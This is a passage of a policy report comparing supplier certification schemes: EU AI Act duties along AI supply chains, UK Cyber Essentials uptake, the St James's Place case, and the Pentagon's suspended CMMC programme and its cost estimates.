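CERRE found no rule directly requiring a firm that modifies a system to inform the original provider. It is also unclear whether a provider that has prohibited high-risk modifications must still sign a written agreement when its system becomes a component of a high-risk product.

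The hospital, as a deployer, would have fewer duties than the app firm. Under Article 26, which the amendments left unchanged, deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. They must also tell the provider about risks and serious incidents, so some information flows back up the chain. Deployers of any AI system must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.

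### Outside assessment, self-assessment and standards

The Act already resembles a tiered certification scheme. Providers of most systems on the high-risk list assess their own systems and declare that they comply, as the recruitment tool's provider would. Some other systems need an assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for the task.

Among the listed purposes, only biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition, may need a notified body. Providers can assess these systems themselves if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the law for that product. Medical devices above the lowest risk class generally need a notified body. Where product law allows self-assessment, manufacturers of high-risk AI products can use it only if they have applied harmonised standards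 or the Commission's common specifications for all the Act's technical requirements.

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and that the EU lists in its Official Journal. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider can comply in other ways, but then it has to show that its method is good enough. A certificate for another standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, does not create this presumption unless the EU has listed that standard. The code of practice for general-purpose models does not create it either, though developers can use the code to demonstrate compliance.

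The harmonised standards are late. Without them, a small firm has to work out for itself what "accurate" or "robust" requires of its product, and an assessor has no agreed benchmark. In the July amendments, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union postponed the high-risk rules, citing the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The amendments also instruct the Commission to request further standards to help manufacturers comply with the Act and product-safety law together.

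Notified bodies also need approval for AI work. For 18 months, the amendments let bodies already approved under product-safety law assess AI in the same products, if they have met certain competence and independence requirements. They must apply for full approval within that time. The new approval categories include separate codes for generative AI and for emerging technologies, including AI agents, so approval to assess one kind of AI does not automatically cover another.

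### Dates and relief for small firms

The EU published amendments to the AI Act on 24 July 2026, and they took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). They postponed the main duties for high-risk AI from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used for purposes listed in the Act. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. Duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

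| Organisation | What triggers its duties | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | A general-purpose model | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary | August 2025 |
| Developer | A model with systemic risk | Also testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | August 2025 |
| Fine-tuner | More than a third of the original's compute | Documentation of its changes | August 2025 |
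| App firm or integrator | Becoming the provider of a high-risk system | Risk management, documentation, conformity assessment | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Hospital | Using a high-risk system | Human oversight, monitoring, logs, incident reports | December 2027 or August 2028 |

High-risk systems on the market before these dates are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A vendor could therefore delay an improvement to keep the exemption, although few AI products stay the same for long.

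Small and medium-sized firms can use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and notified bodies must accept it. They can also meet parts of the quality-management requirement in a simpler way, which previously only microenterprises could do. Firms with partner or linked companies do not qualify for this second concession, which can exclude start-ups with a large corporate investor.

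Maximum fines are also lower for small firms. For breaching most high-risk duties, a large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A small firm's maximum is the lower of the two, so an app firm with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €30,000.

This relief mostly reduces paperwork and penalties. A small provider must still meet the same technical requirements as a large one, and the eight-person firm may already have qualified as a microenterprise for the simpler quality system.

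### The dispute over small modifications

The strongest objection to the one-third rule is that it measures the compute used to modify a model and ignores the effect on the model's safeguards. A small fine-tune can weaken safeguards that took the developer far more effort to build. Suppose a fine-tuner used 10²¹ operations to remove a model's refusals to help with chemical weapons, then released the model for general use. The fine-tuner would not become a model provider, and the high-risk rules would not apply either, because the model has no listed purpose. The original developer's duties would continue if its model had systemic risk, but the developer might have no control over the modified copy.

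The gap is narrower in the hospital example. If the app suggested doses, its provider would have to show that the whole system was accurate and robust, whichever firm had weakened it. The fine-tuner would then have to provide information under a written agreement, even though it had used too little computing power to count as a model provider. This protection applies only to high-risk products, and for medical devices it does not begin until August 2028. Other laws cover part of the remaining gap. Williams and colleagues note that EU data-protection law applies to personal data used in fine-tuning, and that the Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products.

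The Commission defends the high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models without an excessive burden. The number of variants on Hugging Face supports this view. If developers had to document and test every variant, many would probably stop publishing them or ignore the law, and regulators could check only a few of the variants.

CERRE similarly argues that, for high-risk systems, a broad definition of substantial modification could discourage firms from improving their products. This is plausible because an update that fixes a fault could trigger a new assessment, but CERRE offers only hypothetical cases and doesn't measure costs. Its series of papers also received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition, though CERRE states that the views are the author's own.

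CERRE accepts that many small updates can add up to a substantial change, and suggests that regulators could consider a periodic check for this. The same idea could apply to models, because several fine-tuners in a row could each stay below the one-third threshold even if their changes were substantial in total.

Williams and colleagues add that a firm that modifies a model may not have enough access to it, or information about it, to find the risks its changes create, so a duty to test could produce reports of little value. Making the original developer responsible is also difficult, because the developer cannot predict every modification and might respond by restricting harmless ones. The regulator might also be unable to act directly when the developer's measures fail. For the riskiest modifiers, Williams and colleagues favour targeted duties, which could include reporting incidents.

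The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether regulators can identify the dangerous modifications without examining all of them. Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of safeguards. The July amendments use a different approach for one kind of harm. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned placing on the market systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended to produce such material, and systems that can foreseeably and reproducibly produce it and lack reasonable safeguards. It has no compute threshold, so it can apply to a fine-tuner that removes an image model's filters and sells the result as an app. A similar rule for other dangerous capabilities would need an equally clear description of the harm and a test for whether the safeguards were adequate.

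Extending duties to more firms would also require a less labor-intensive method of supervision. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to continue them alongside its formal powers. It can hold such discussions with a few dozen model developers, but not with every firm that fine-tunes their models.

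## How far has Cyber Essentials spread through UK supply chains?

Cyber Essentials is a British certification scheme for basic cybersecurity. The government launched it in 2014 and has since tried several ways to get companies to demand it from their suppliers, so there is unusually good evidence on how far such demands spread. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cybersecurity, owns the scheme, and a company called IASME has run it alone since April 2020. IASME licenses more than 400 private firms to assess applicants and issue certificates, which lets the scheme handle tens of thousands of organisations a year at little cost to the government.

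### Five controls and two levels

Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) describes the five technical controls that every applicant needs. Firewalls must expose only safe and necessary services to the internet. Computers must run only the services they need for their role. User accounts must belong to authorised people and give them access only to what their work requires. Applicants must also stop known malware from running and install available fixes for known security flaws. These controls protect against common attacks by people with little skill, which the NCSC compares to a thief checking whether a front door is unlocked. The controls are not enough against a skilled attacker targeting a particular organisation.

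The first level is a verified self-assessment. The firm answers an online questionnaire, someone at board level signs it off, and a certification body reviews the answers and supporting documents. The second level, Cyber Essentials Plus, has the same five controls, but an assessor also tests a sample of the firm's systems. A firm must complete the Plus audit within three months of getting the standard certificate, according to *How do you become cyber certified*, a guide from the accountants' professional body, ICAEW. Both certificates last 12 months. In April 2026, the marking became stricter on multi-factor authentication and prompt security updates, according to IASME's *Important Update*.

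The two levels therefore impose the same obligations but differ in how closely somebody checks the firm. Even a Plus certificate for the eight-person app firm in the invented chain would cover its computers but not the notes its app writes.

### Uptake by size of firm

The government publishes quarterly counts of certificates. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) divides these counts by official estimates of the number of UK businesses with employees. CyberSmart is a cybersecurity vendor with an interest in the scheme's growth, but it publishes the figures behind its calculations.

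| Size of firm | Certificates, year to June 2026 | Of which also Plus | Certificates as a share of employers | Same share two years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (250 or more staff) | 4,302 | 2,150 | 51.6% | 40.4% |
| Medium (50 to 249) | 9,151 | 3,679 | 23.8% | 17.6% |
| Small (10 to 49) | 16,237 | 4,801 | 7.4% | 5.2% |
| Micro (under 10) | 16,555 | 4,555 | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| All | 46,245 | 15,185 | 3.3% | not given |

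The government's website gives a total of 61,430 because it adds the two levels of certification together. This counts firms with Cyber Essentials Plus twice, since they also have a standard certificate. The better total is 46,245.

Small and micro firms hold about 71% of the certificates, but only because there are so many of them. In an AI supply chain, the app firm would be in the group with the lowest certification rate. Growth is steady but starts from a low base. In the latest year, the share of small firms with a certificate rose by 1.2 percentage points, a 19% increase. Half of small firms would hold a certificate in about 35 years if the share kept rising by 1.2 points a year, or in about 11 years if it kept growing by 19% a year.

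These percentages are probably too high, especially for large companies. A large company can hold several certificates for different networks, and CyberSmart counts each one. The certificate counts also seem to include public bodies and charities, which are not in the number of employers.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covered a random sample of 2,112 businesses, questioned between August and December 2025. It found that 35% of large businesses reported adhering to Cyber Essentials, well below CyberSmart's 52%, while 12% of small ones did, above CyberSmart's 7.4%. Multiple certificates could explain much of the gap for large companies. Some small firms may have answered yes because they follow the controls without holding a certificate. The answers are also uncertain because 18% of businesses didn't know whether they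 adhered to Cyber Essentials, Cyber Essentials Plus or the international security standard ISO 27001. Still, both sources show that large firms are several times as likely as small ones to be certified.

Good practice may have spread further than certificates. In the same survey, 24% of all businesses and 70% of large businesses reported having controls in all five areas. But firms can be wrong about their own security. Some certified organisations told Pye Tait Consulting that getting certified had revealed weaknesses they had not known about.

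Firms that join Cyber Essentials mostly stay in it. In the second quarter of 2026, renewals equalled about 85% of the certificates issued a year earlier. This is the lowest figure in a series that has ranged up to 90%, though one low quarter could be chance. The scheme's main limit is that few small firms join.

### Why firms certify

Applicants for the standard certificate say why they want it. The government's quarterly figures on these reasons cover 46,147 certificates for the same year, slightly fewer than the annual total because of revisions.

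| Reason given | Certificates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| To give customers confidence | 18,301 | 39.7% |
| To improve security generally | 13,765 | 29.8% |
| A commercial contract required it | 5,736 | 12.4% |
| A government contract required it | 5,291 | 11.5% |
| A regulator, insurer or grant provider required it | 2,426 | 5.3% |
| Other | 628 | 1.4% |

On these figures, someone other than the holder required about 29% of the certificates. Commercial contracts, the closest match to the hospital's demand on its integrator, account for about 12% of all certificates, or roughly one for every 250 UK employers.

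The categories are a poor measure of pressure from customers. A firm that certifies "to give customers confidence" may have lost a bid for lack of a certificate, or may know that its largest customer will soon ask for one. CyberSmart counts every firm that gave this answer as having chosen freely, but acknowledges that this probably overstates how many did. The share of firms answering that customers required a certificate has fallen to zero, probably because the form changed, and those firms now have to pick another answer. If every firm that wanted to reassure customers was responding to pressure, the share under outside pressure would be 69%. The true figure is presumably between 29% and 69%.

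Pye Tait Consulting found a higher share than 29% when it asked certified organisations for their main reason for first joining. 35% cited a contract, and another 17% cited a customer's requirement. The evaluation's summary attributes the 35% to government contracts, but the survey answer did not specify whose contract it was. Firms that join because of a contract may also later renew for other reasons, which would lower the share in the government's figures.

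Commercial contracts accounted for 12.6% of certificates in the year to June 2024 and almost the same share two years later. Over those two years, the annual number of certificates rose from about 32,900 to about 46,100, so formal requirements grew only about as fast as the scheme itself. Firms that wanted to give customers confidence made up about three-fifths of the increase. Much of the growth therefore seems to come from firms that expect customers to care. ISO 9000 spread in a similar way among firms that no customer had asked to certify.

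### How many buyers ask

DSIT found that 15% of British businesses had formally reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers and 6% had reviewed their wider supply chain. Among large businesses, the figures were 48% and 24%. Just 3% of all businesses required suppliers to have Cyber Essentials, and only 17% had heard of the scheme.

The share of large businesses that required their suppliers to have Cyber Essentials rose from 10% to 26% in a year. Only 155 large businesses took part in the latest survey, so the 26% could be off by about seven points either way, but DSIT found the increase statistically significant. In interviews conducted alongside the survey, some businesses linked their boards' growing interest in cybersecurity to serious attacks reported in the media. Ministers also wrote to leading companies in October 2025, during the survey, asking them to use Cyber Essentials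 in their supply chains.

Some buyers ask for the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus. A large property business told the researchers that it now requires Plus from all new suppliers because it means an outside auditor has tested their systems. Others accept weaker security when they want a product badly enough. A medium-sized wholesaler adopted customer-management software that did not support multi-factor authentication, even though a member of staff had raised the problem beforehand.

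Certified firms do not reliably pass the requirement on, so it rarely gets beyond the buyer's immediate suppliers. Pye Tait Consulting found that 15% of certified firms required certificates from their own suppliers and planned to continue, while another 33% were considering it. As a rough estimate for the coverage model, if 26% of large buyers require a certificate from a supplier, and 15% of those suppliers require one from the next firm, the requirement reaches that next firm about 4% of the time. The true figure may be lower, because a business that requires certificates from some suppliers may not require them from all, or higher in sectors with strict contracts.

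A certificate also removes only part of the work of vetting a supplier. Among certified organisations that vet suppliers, the average check took about 264 minutes. They estimated that a check took 58 minutes less if the supplier had the standard certificate and 84 minutes less if it had Cyber Essentials Plus. One large company told the evaluators that no customer's questionnaire had ever let it skip questions because it was certified.

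### Whether certified firms are safer

There is reasonable technical evidence that the controls work. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2019 study by Such and colleagues, who identified 137 vulnerabilities that applied to at least one of 20 small and medium-sized firms. The five controls fully dealt with 69% of these and partly with another 29%. The study shows what the controls can do if a firm applies them properly, but it can't show how many certified firms do so throughout the year.

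The 2024 evaluation tried to measure the scheme's effects. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 organisations that held or had once held a certificate, and compared them with 516 that had never had one. The researchers also interviewed 33 of the certified organisations. Most liked the scheme, and 82% were confident that the controls protected them better against common threats.

This is weak evidence of fewer attacks. Certification bodies sent the survey to their own clients, so the respondents were not a random sample. Only 6% of the organisations telephoned for the comparison group took part. Opinions also did little to distinguish the groups, since 96% of certified organisations agreed that they took cybersecurity seriously, and so did 94% of those that had never certified. Among organisations that used the scheme to manage supply-chain risk, 8% said they had seen fewer incidents, 35% said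 they had not and 57% could not tell.

Insurance claims are a better measure because they record losses instead of opinions. The evaluation repeats an NCSC figure, based on claims from 2022, that organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims than others with the same policy. Some of the difference may well be due to the controls, but firms that seek certification may already be more careful than those that don't. Eligible firms with a turnover under £20 million also get £25,000 of cover free with their certificate, and a firm that never chose or paid for its insurance might be less likely to claim on it. The NCSC's comparison does not separate these explanations. Data Connect's *How St James's Place Used Cyber Essentials*, an article by a firm that sells certification, puts the difference at 92% but does not cite a source.

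### St James's Place

The wealth manager St James's Place is the closest precedent for a company that requires downstream firms to hold a certificate. It creates pensions and investments and provides central IT systems, but more than 2,800 independent businesses advise clients and sell the products under its brand. These businesses range from one or two people to more than 300. Its relationship to them is roughly that of an AI developer to the firms that build products on its model.

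Matthew Smith, divisional director of cybersecurity at St James's Place, described the programme in an interview with IASME. The company began to certify its central business to Cyber Essentials Plus in 2016. It later became concerned that security varied too much among its partners, who hold sensitive client data. It considered prescribing particular security products but decided to let each business choose its own, provided it passed the Plus audit. Smith called Plus essential because the company wanted independent proof that the controls worked. The company could not have audited 2,800 businesses itself, but the partners could choose from over 300 certification bodies.

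The chief executive publicly backed the requirement, but the company still had to work hard to persuade partners who thought they would never be attacked. Staff held briefings around the country, ran webinars and told partners about real attacks on businesses like theirs. Smith acknowledged that Plus was "no small cost" for partners. More than 1,600 businesses, over half the network, got through the process in six months. By comparison, only about 7% of small British firms hold even the standard certificate, 12 years after the scheme began.

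Smith reported that security incidents among the partners had fallen by around 80% since 2023, and he attributed this to the controls. The fall may be real, but the figure comes from the company and has no control group. Smith did not explain what counted as an incident or how many there were at the start. The training alone could have reduced incidents. Companies also tend to start security programmes after a bad spell, when numbers might have fallen anyway. St James's Place could have tested the controls' effect better by comparing partners who certified early with those still waiting, since both groups shared the same brand and central systems.

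Retellings have made the 80% reduction sound more impressive. *From pledge to practice*, published by CIISec, a professional body for security specialists, says it happened "overnight". The NCSC quotes Smith as crediting "Cyber Essentials", but he had credited Cyber Essentials Plus, which he said in the same interview gave far more assurance than the standard certificate. A reader of the NCSC's version could easily conclude that the standard certificate's questionnaire had produced the reduction.

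The case is much stronger evidence about reach. St James's Place had a direct contract with every partner and got most of them through an outside audit within months. An AI developer would find this harder. The advisers depend on St James's Place for their brand and products, while the app firm could switch to another model. St James's Place also needed only an existing audit of ordinary office systems, whereas no comparable network of auditors is ready to test how a modified model behaves.

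### From promotion to requirement

The NCSC advises companies to require the certificate. Its *Cyber Essentials Supply Chain Playbook* warns that only promoting the scheme to a small group of suppliers will have limited impact, and that significant improvements depend on a requirement. The NCSC bases this on its own experience and gives no figures. The claim fits what happened at St James's Place, though the company combined its requirement with a great deal of persuasion.

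The playbook offers buyers ways to make a requirement easier to meet. They can pay for vouchers towards a supplier's certificate or for 20 hours of help from an adviser. They can also check up to 5,000 suppliers at once with IASME's free search tool, instead of relying on each supplier to send a certificate. An AI scheme could copy this tool fairly easily, and it would help buyers find out when a certificate has lapsed, which they may never learn with a contract alone.

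The playbook does less to extend the requirement beyond immediate suppliers. Whether suppliers must put the same requirement into their subcontracts is only one of several points it lists for buyers to consider. The scheme is also national, so for suppliers abroad the NCSC suggests asking for the same controls and verifying them another way. A British hospital buying an AI product would often face this problem, because the model's developer or fine-tuner may well be in another country.

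On 7 July 2026 the UK government launched the voluntary *Cyber Resilience Pledge* to get large companies to act together in demanding Cyber Essentials from their suppliers. Signatories promise to make cybersecurity a board responsibility, join a free NCSC warning service, and "require Cyber Essentials across supply chains". They must register for the supplier search tool within two months.

The detailed commitment is softer than that phrase suggests. The UK government's *Government Cyber Resilience Pledge Pack* requires signatories to audit how many of their suppliers are certified and present the results to the board. They then take a "risk-based approach" to requiring certificates. The board can exempt suppliers if this fits the company's appetite for risk and it gets adequate assurance in other ways. Exemptions are sensible for suppliers that pose little cyber risk, but they also allow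 a company to keep the pledge without requiring many certificates. Signatories should encourage their suppliers to take the same steps, but they do not have to require it.

About 60 organisations, including Deloitte and Vodafone, had signed the pledge by its launch, according to ITPro's *UK’s Cyber Resilience Pledge gathers momentum as 60 firms sign up*. Another 25 had joined by 20 July, according to govukdiff (2026), which tracks changes to government web pages. Tesco and Serco were among them, but many of the others were small security consultancies, which have few suppliers and something to gain from the publicity. Tesco alone could have more effect on suppliers than all of these consultancies combined. The latest certificate figures end in June 2026, before the launch, so they can't show any effect. If the pledge works, certification rates among small and micro firms should start to rise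 faster, and more applicants should cite a commercial contract as a reason for applying.

In its May newsletter, DSIT (2026) announced £90 million for cyber resilience, focused on smaller businesses and priority sectors such as NHS suppliers. Some of this money will help firms adopt basic protections such as Cyber Essentials. If the number of certificates rises, it may be hard to tell whether the funding or the pledge was responsible.

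### Defence Cyber Certification

The Ministry of Defence has built a larger tiered scheme on top of Cyber Essentials. *One Year of Defence Cyber Certification* (2026), from the ministry's digital branch, Defence Digital, describes four levels, numbered 0 to 3. A supplier needs Cyber Essentials or Cyber Essentials Plus, as appropriate, for its business-critical systems, and broader controls on governance, risk and resilience. It attests every year and fully recertifies every three years. The same network of certification bodies does the assessments, and any organisation can apply, even without a defence contract.

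Unlike in Cyber Essentials, the higher levels here add obligations as well as closer checking. A small supplier can start with a certificate that its other customers already recognise, then add to it if it takes on more sensitive work. This would suit an AI scheme because the app firm would not have to start again when its product moved from drafting notes to suggesting doses.

The ministry began using the certificates as its way to check suppliers in December 2025, according to CyberSmart's *2026 Mid-Year Cyber Review* (2026), though certification was not yet a legal requirement in mid-2026. The ministry has asked all its industry partners to reach Level 0 by 31 December 2026. Its director of cyber defence and risk, Eleanor Fairford, told suppliers to set suitable timetables for their subcontractors and to leave any higher levels those firms need until after that date. This gives the main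 contractors time to certify first, but it delays the stricter checks on the firms the ministry finds hardest to monitor.

The first year's results are limited. In its anniversary post in May 2026, Defence Digital reported rapid growth in the number of certification bodies and assessors but did not give the number of certified suppliers. The scheme had increased its capacity to assess firms, which it must do before it can enforce a deadline. It will be clearer whether the ministry's request has reached subcontractors once the ministry publishes how many of them hold a certificate.

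## What does certification cost small firms, and why did the Pentagon suspend its scheme?

The Pentagon tried to go further than the British defence ministry. Under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), it planned to award many contracts from 10 November 2026 only to firms that had passed an outside cybersecurity assessment. Many of their subcontractors would have needed one too. It suspended the plan in July, mainly because of the cost to small firms. An AI scheme with outside audits would face the same difficulty, since many of the firms near the user are small.

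### How CMMC works

The US Congress's audit agency, GAO, estimates in *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) that about 200,000 companies supply the Pentagon, roughly three-quarters of them small. CMMC sorts these companies by the information they handle. Federal contract information is non-public information from a government contract. Controlled unclassified information is not secret, but a law or government policy requires it to be protected. Plans for a weapon part might be an example.

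| Level | Information the firm handles | Security requirements | Who assesses the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The firm itself, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The firm itself, or an outside organisation if the information is defence-related, every three years |
| 3 | Critical controlled information | The same 110 and 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

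Firms at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply. At Level 2, the 110 requirements are the same whether a firm assesses itself or pays an outside assessor. An outside assessor reads the firm's policies and technical records, interviews employees and tests some security measures, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Private organisations carry out these assessments using individually certified assessors. Each organisation must pass a government assessment of its own systems before an accreditation body, The Cyber AB, authorises it.

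The flow-down rule, section 170.23 of the CMMC regulation, also depends on what information a subcontractor handles. JD Supra's *DoD Begins Phased Implementation of CMMC Final Rule* explains that a main contractor must pass the requirement on to subcontractors that need protected information to do their work. A subcontractor that handles only federal contract information needs Level 1. One that handles controlled information needs Level 2, with an outside assessment if the main contract requires it. A subcontractor that receives neither kind needs no certificate.

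This limit makes sense for a scheme that protects secrets, but it would work badly for AI safety. In the hospital example, the app firm handles patients' records, so a rule like this would cover it. The fine-tuner might never see those records, and the rule would then exempt it, even though its training could have removed the model's safeguards. An AI scheme would need a flow-down rule that depends on what a firm can change in the product as well as what it can read.

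### Too few assessors

The first of four phases began on 10 November 2025, when the Pentagon started putting CMMC requirements into contracts. Firms could mostly meet them by assessing themselves. A year later, the second phase would have made outside assessments a common condition of contracts. Government-led Level 3 assessments would have followed in November 2027, and the scheme would have covered all relevant contracts from November 2028.

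In its March 2026 report, GAO found that the Pentagon had planned most of this adequately, but that there was a gap in its planning for problems outside its control, above all the risk that private firms could not carry out enough assessments. In December 2025 there were 92 authorised assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors, of whom 290 were qualified to lead an assessment. Another 28 organisations were seeking authorisation. Pentagon officials told GAO that leaders could waive the requirement if serious problems arose. GAO replied that waivers would not fix the shortage and that too many of them could defeat the purpose of the scheme.

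By March 2026, 103 organisations could carry out assessments and firms held 1,074 Level 2 certificates, according to *CMMC News 2026* (2026), an event log kept by the compliance software company Secureframe. That is about one certificate for every 190 Pentagon suppliers, many of which would never have needed one.

Officials later described the shortage less carefully. In a news release on the suspension, the Small Business Administration, a federal agency, compared more than 120,000 small firms with "only about 100 approved assessors" (SBA, 2026). But the 100 were organisations, and there were more than six times as many individual assessors. The 120,000 probably includes firms that could have assessed themselves, since the release mentions both self-assessment and outside assessment. It would also be about 80% of all the small firms supplying the Pentagon, whereas CSIS reports that the Pentagon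 expected most small firms to need only Level 1.

Even so, there were too few assessors. If an assessment takes a team of three assessors two weeks and each team completes 25 a year, the 633 assessors would form 211 teams and complete about 5,300 assessments a year. Certificates last three years, so these teams could keep about 16,000 firms certified. Covering 120,000 firms would take about 4,800 assessors, and covering 40,000 would take 1,600. The team size and speed are assumptions, but *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) also cites experts who said the scheme needed thousands of assessors.

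A shortage like this also raises prices, because firms with a contract at stake will compete for the few available dates. Cyber Essentials has avoided the problem at its lower level, where a certification body only reviews a questionnaire. An AI scheme that required testing of each modified model would be closer to CMMC and would need assessors with much rarer skills.

### The suspension

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the scheme's second phase and all later milestones. In its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the Department of War (the name the US Department of Defense now uses) blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and cited reports that the scheme was driving innovative companies out of defence work. Two memos put the decision into effect, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). One set up a task force to reform the scheme, and the other gave procurement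 officials interim instructions.

Officials may now ask only for self-assessments at Level 1 or Level 2. According to Secureframe, they must remove outside and government-led CMMC assessments from open tenders immediately, and from existing contracts when they next extend or amend them. Contractors still have the same duties to protect the information, and the government still inspects selected firms itself.

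DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2* quotes the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, as saying "the math just simply doesn't math" for small and medium-sized firms to comply by November. Davies also told reporters that firms which had already improved their security had not wasted their money. That may be true of the money they spent on security, but a firm that paid early for an outside assessment must now compete for Pentagon contracts against firms that did not. If the Pentagon sets another deadline, suppliers will have good reason to wait until they see whether it is enforced.

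### What the cost estimates count

The estimates in the debate differ by a factor of almost 20 because they count different things.

| Estimate | Who made it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $31,000 | Pentagon | The assessment organisation's fee for a small firm at Level 2 |
| $102,000 | Pentagon | That fee, plus the firm's own preparation, paperwork and staff time, and its affirmation |
| $388,600 | SBA | Total cost of compliance for a small firm that can assess itself |
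| $593,800 | SBA | Total cost of compliance for a small firm that needs an outside assessment |

The Pentagon's figures exclude the cost of buying new systems, hiring security staff and repairing a weak network. CSIS considers this reasonable, because firms that handle controlled information have had to implement the controls since 2017. The SBA's higher figures cover total compliance. They are also amounts that costs "can reach", so a typical small firm may pay less.

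On the SBA's figures, the suspension removes only part of the burden. A firm that assesses itself still faces costs of about $388,600, or 65% of the total for a firm that needs an outside assessor. The $205,200 difference is twice the Pentagon's estimate for the whole assessment, and some of it may well reflect other differences between the two groups of firms. The assessment organisation's $31,000 is about 5% of the SBA total. Even if assessments were free, a firm with poor security would still face most of its costs.

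Davies also said that the later phases could cost small and medium-sized firms more than $7 billion a year. DefenseScoop gives no breakdown. Divided among 120,000 firms, $7 billion is about $58,000 each per year. If each firm paid the SBA's $593,800, the total would be about $71 billion, so the $7 billion figure must be based on costs spread over many years, much lower costs or fewer firms. The $7 billion estimate is a poor guide to what any particular firm would pay.

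### Demands on firms that did not need Level 2

Some of the cost fell on firms that the rule would have left at Level 1 or exempted. CSIS reports that main contractors increasingly required Level 2 of small subcontractors whose work did not involve controlled information. The contractors were unsure whether they would need to share such information later, and a blanket requirement protected them if they did. Some procurement offices also began asking for outside assessments before the second phase started.

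The incentives make this hard to prevent. A main contractor that asks for too little may break its own contract or leak weapons data, whereas the subcontractor pays most of the cost of asking for too much. Defense Daily's *New cybersecurity certification for defense contractors gets underway* notes that a contractor might also require a higher level than its subcontractors would otherwise seek so that it can present a stronger team to the Pentagon.

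Several industry groups told the task force that the Pentagon marked controlled information inconsistently, so contractors could not tell which subcontractors would receive any. The SBA's Office of Advocacy said small firms raised this concern most often. The procurement staff who set the levels also had little training. GAO reports that only 267 of them had completed the introductory CMMC course by September 2025, seven months after it opened. The scheme's managers hoped that about 113,000 would complete it within a year of the scheme's start.

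Large contractors can keep certification clauses in their supplier contracts even after the Pentagon suspends the rule that inspired them. In April 2026, L3Harris's missile business told suppliers that receive controlled information to prove by 30 July that they held any certificate the main contract required, or be excluded from the programme. Lockheed Martin instead gives a "green" rating to suppliers that report a Level 2 assessment, including a self-assessment, and lets them skip its risk questionnaire. Secureframe, which recorded both policies, points out that the July memos do not require contractors to drop requirements they set for their own reasons. Three days after the suspension, Elbit Systems of America told suppliers to check with their buyer before cancelling an assessment.

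An AI scheme could easily produce the same behaviour. The hospital's lawyers may not know whether the app will one day suggest doses, so their safest choice is to ask for the highest level now. The app firm would then pay for an audit designed for a much riskier product. Such demands would spread certificates further, but some of the extra certificates would add cost without making anyone much safer.

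### The case for outside assessment

Defenders of CMMC argue that it mainly required firms to prove they were doing what they had already promised. This is true of the 15 requirements at Level 1 and the 110 at Level 2, which are older than the scheme. Level 3 added 24 requirements from existing government guidance, but it was meant for select contracts. On this view, much of the SBA's $593,800 is the cost of security work that some firms had put off for years.

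The record of self-assessment supports them. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2019 that contractors did not consistently implement the controls, and a 2022 review of ten research contractors found that all ten broke the rules. Ten is a small sample, and the violations may have varied in seriousness. But some firms have fallen far short of what their contracts required. In June 2026 LOGZONE, an Alabama company, agreed to pay $507,144 to settle allegations that it had knowingly claimed payment on two Navy contracts without meeting their cybersecurity terms. Government assessors had scored it at minus 170 on a scale from minus 203 to 110.

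Self-assessment has not obviously become more reliable since. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported that contractors' scores were at a record high, but many contractors doubted them. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) described two surveys with a similar pattern. Kiteworks and CyberSheath, the companies behind the surveys, sell security products or services to contractors, so they benefit if contractors feel unprepared. Their finding is still plausible, because a firm that assesses itself gains contracts from a high score and will probably never be inspected.

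Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, argued in August that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard. *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026) called for keeping the scheme and improving it. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, had taken a similar position on the draft rule. It thought CMMC was in the Pentagon's long-term interest but was concerned about the effect on contractors.

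None of this establishes that outside assessments reduce break-ins by enough to justify their cost. The inspector general's reviews and the LOGZONE case show that self-assessment can fail badly. To measure the benefit of CMMC, the Pentagon would need to compare incidents at certified firms with those at similar firms that assessed themselves. The suspension gives it a chance to do so, because more than a thousand firms already hold certificates and many similar firms do not. However, the firms that got certified early were probably more careful to begin with.

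### The review

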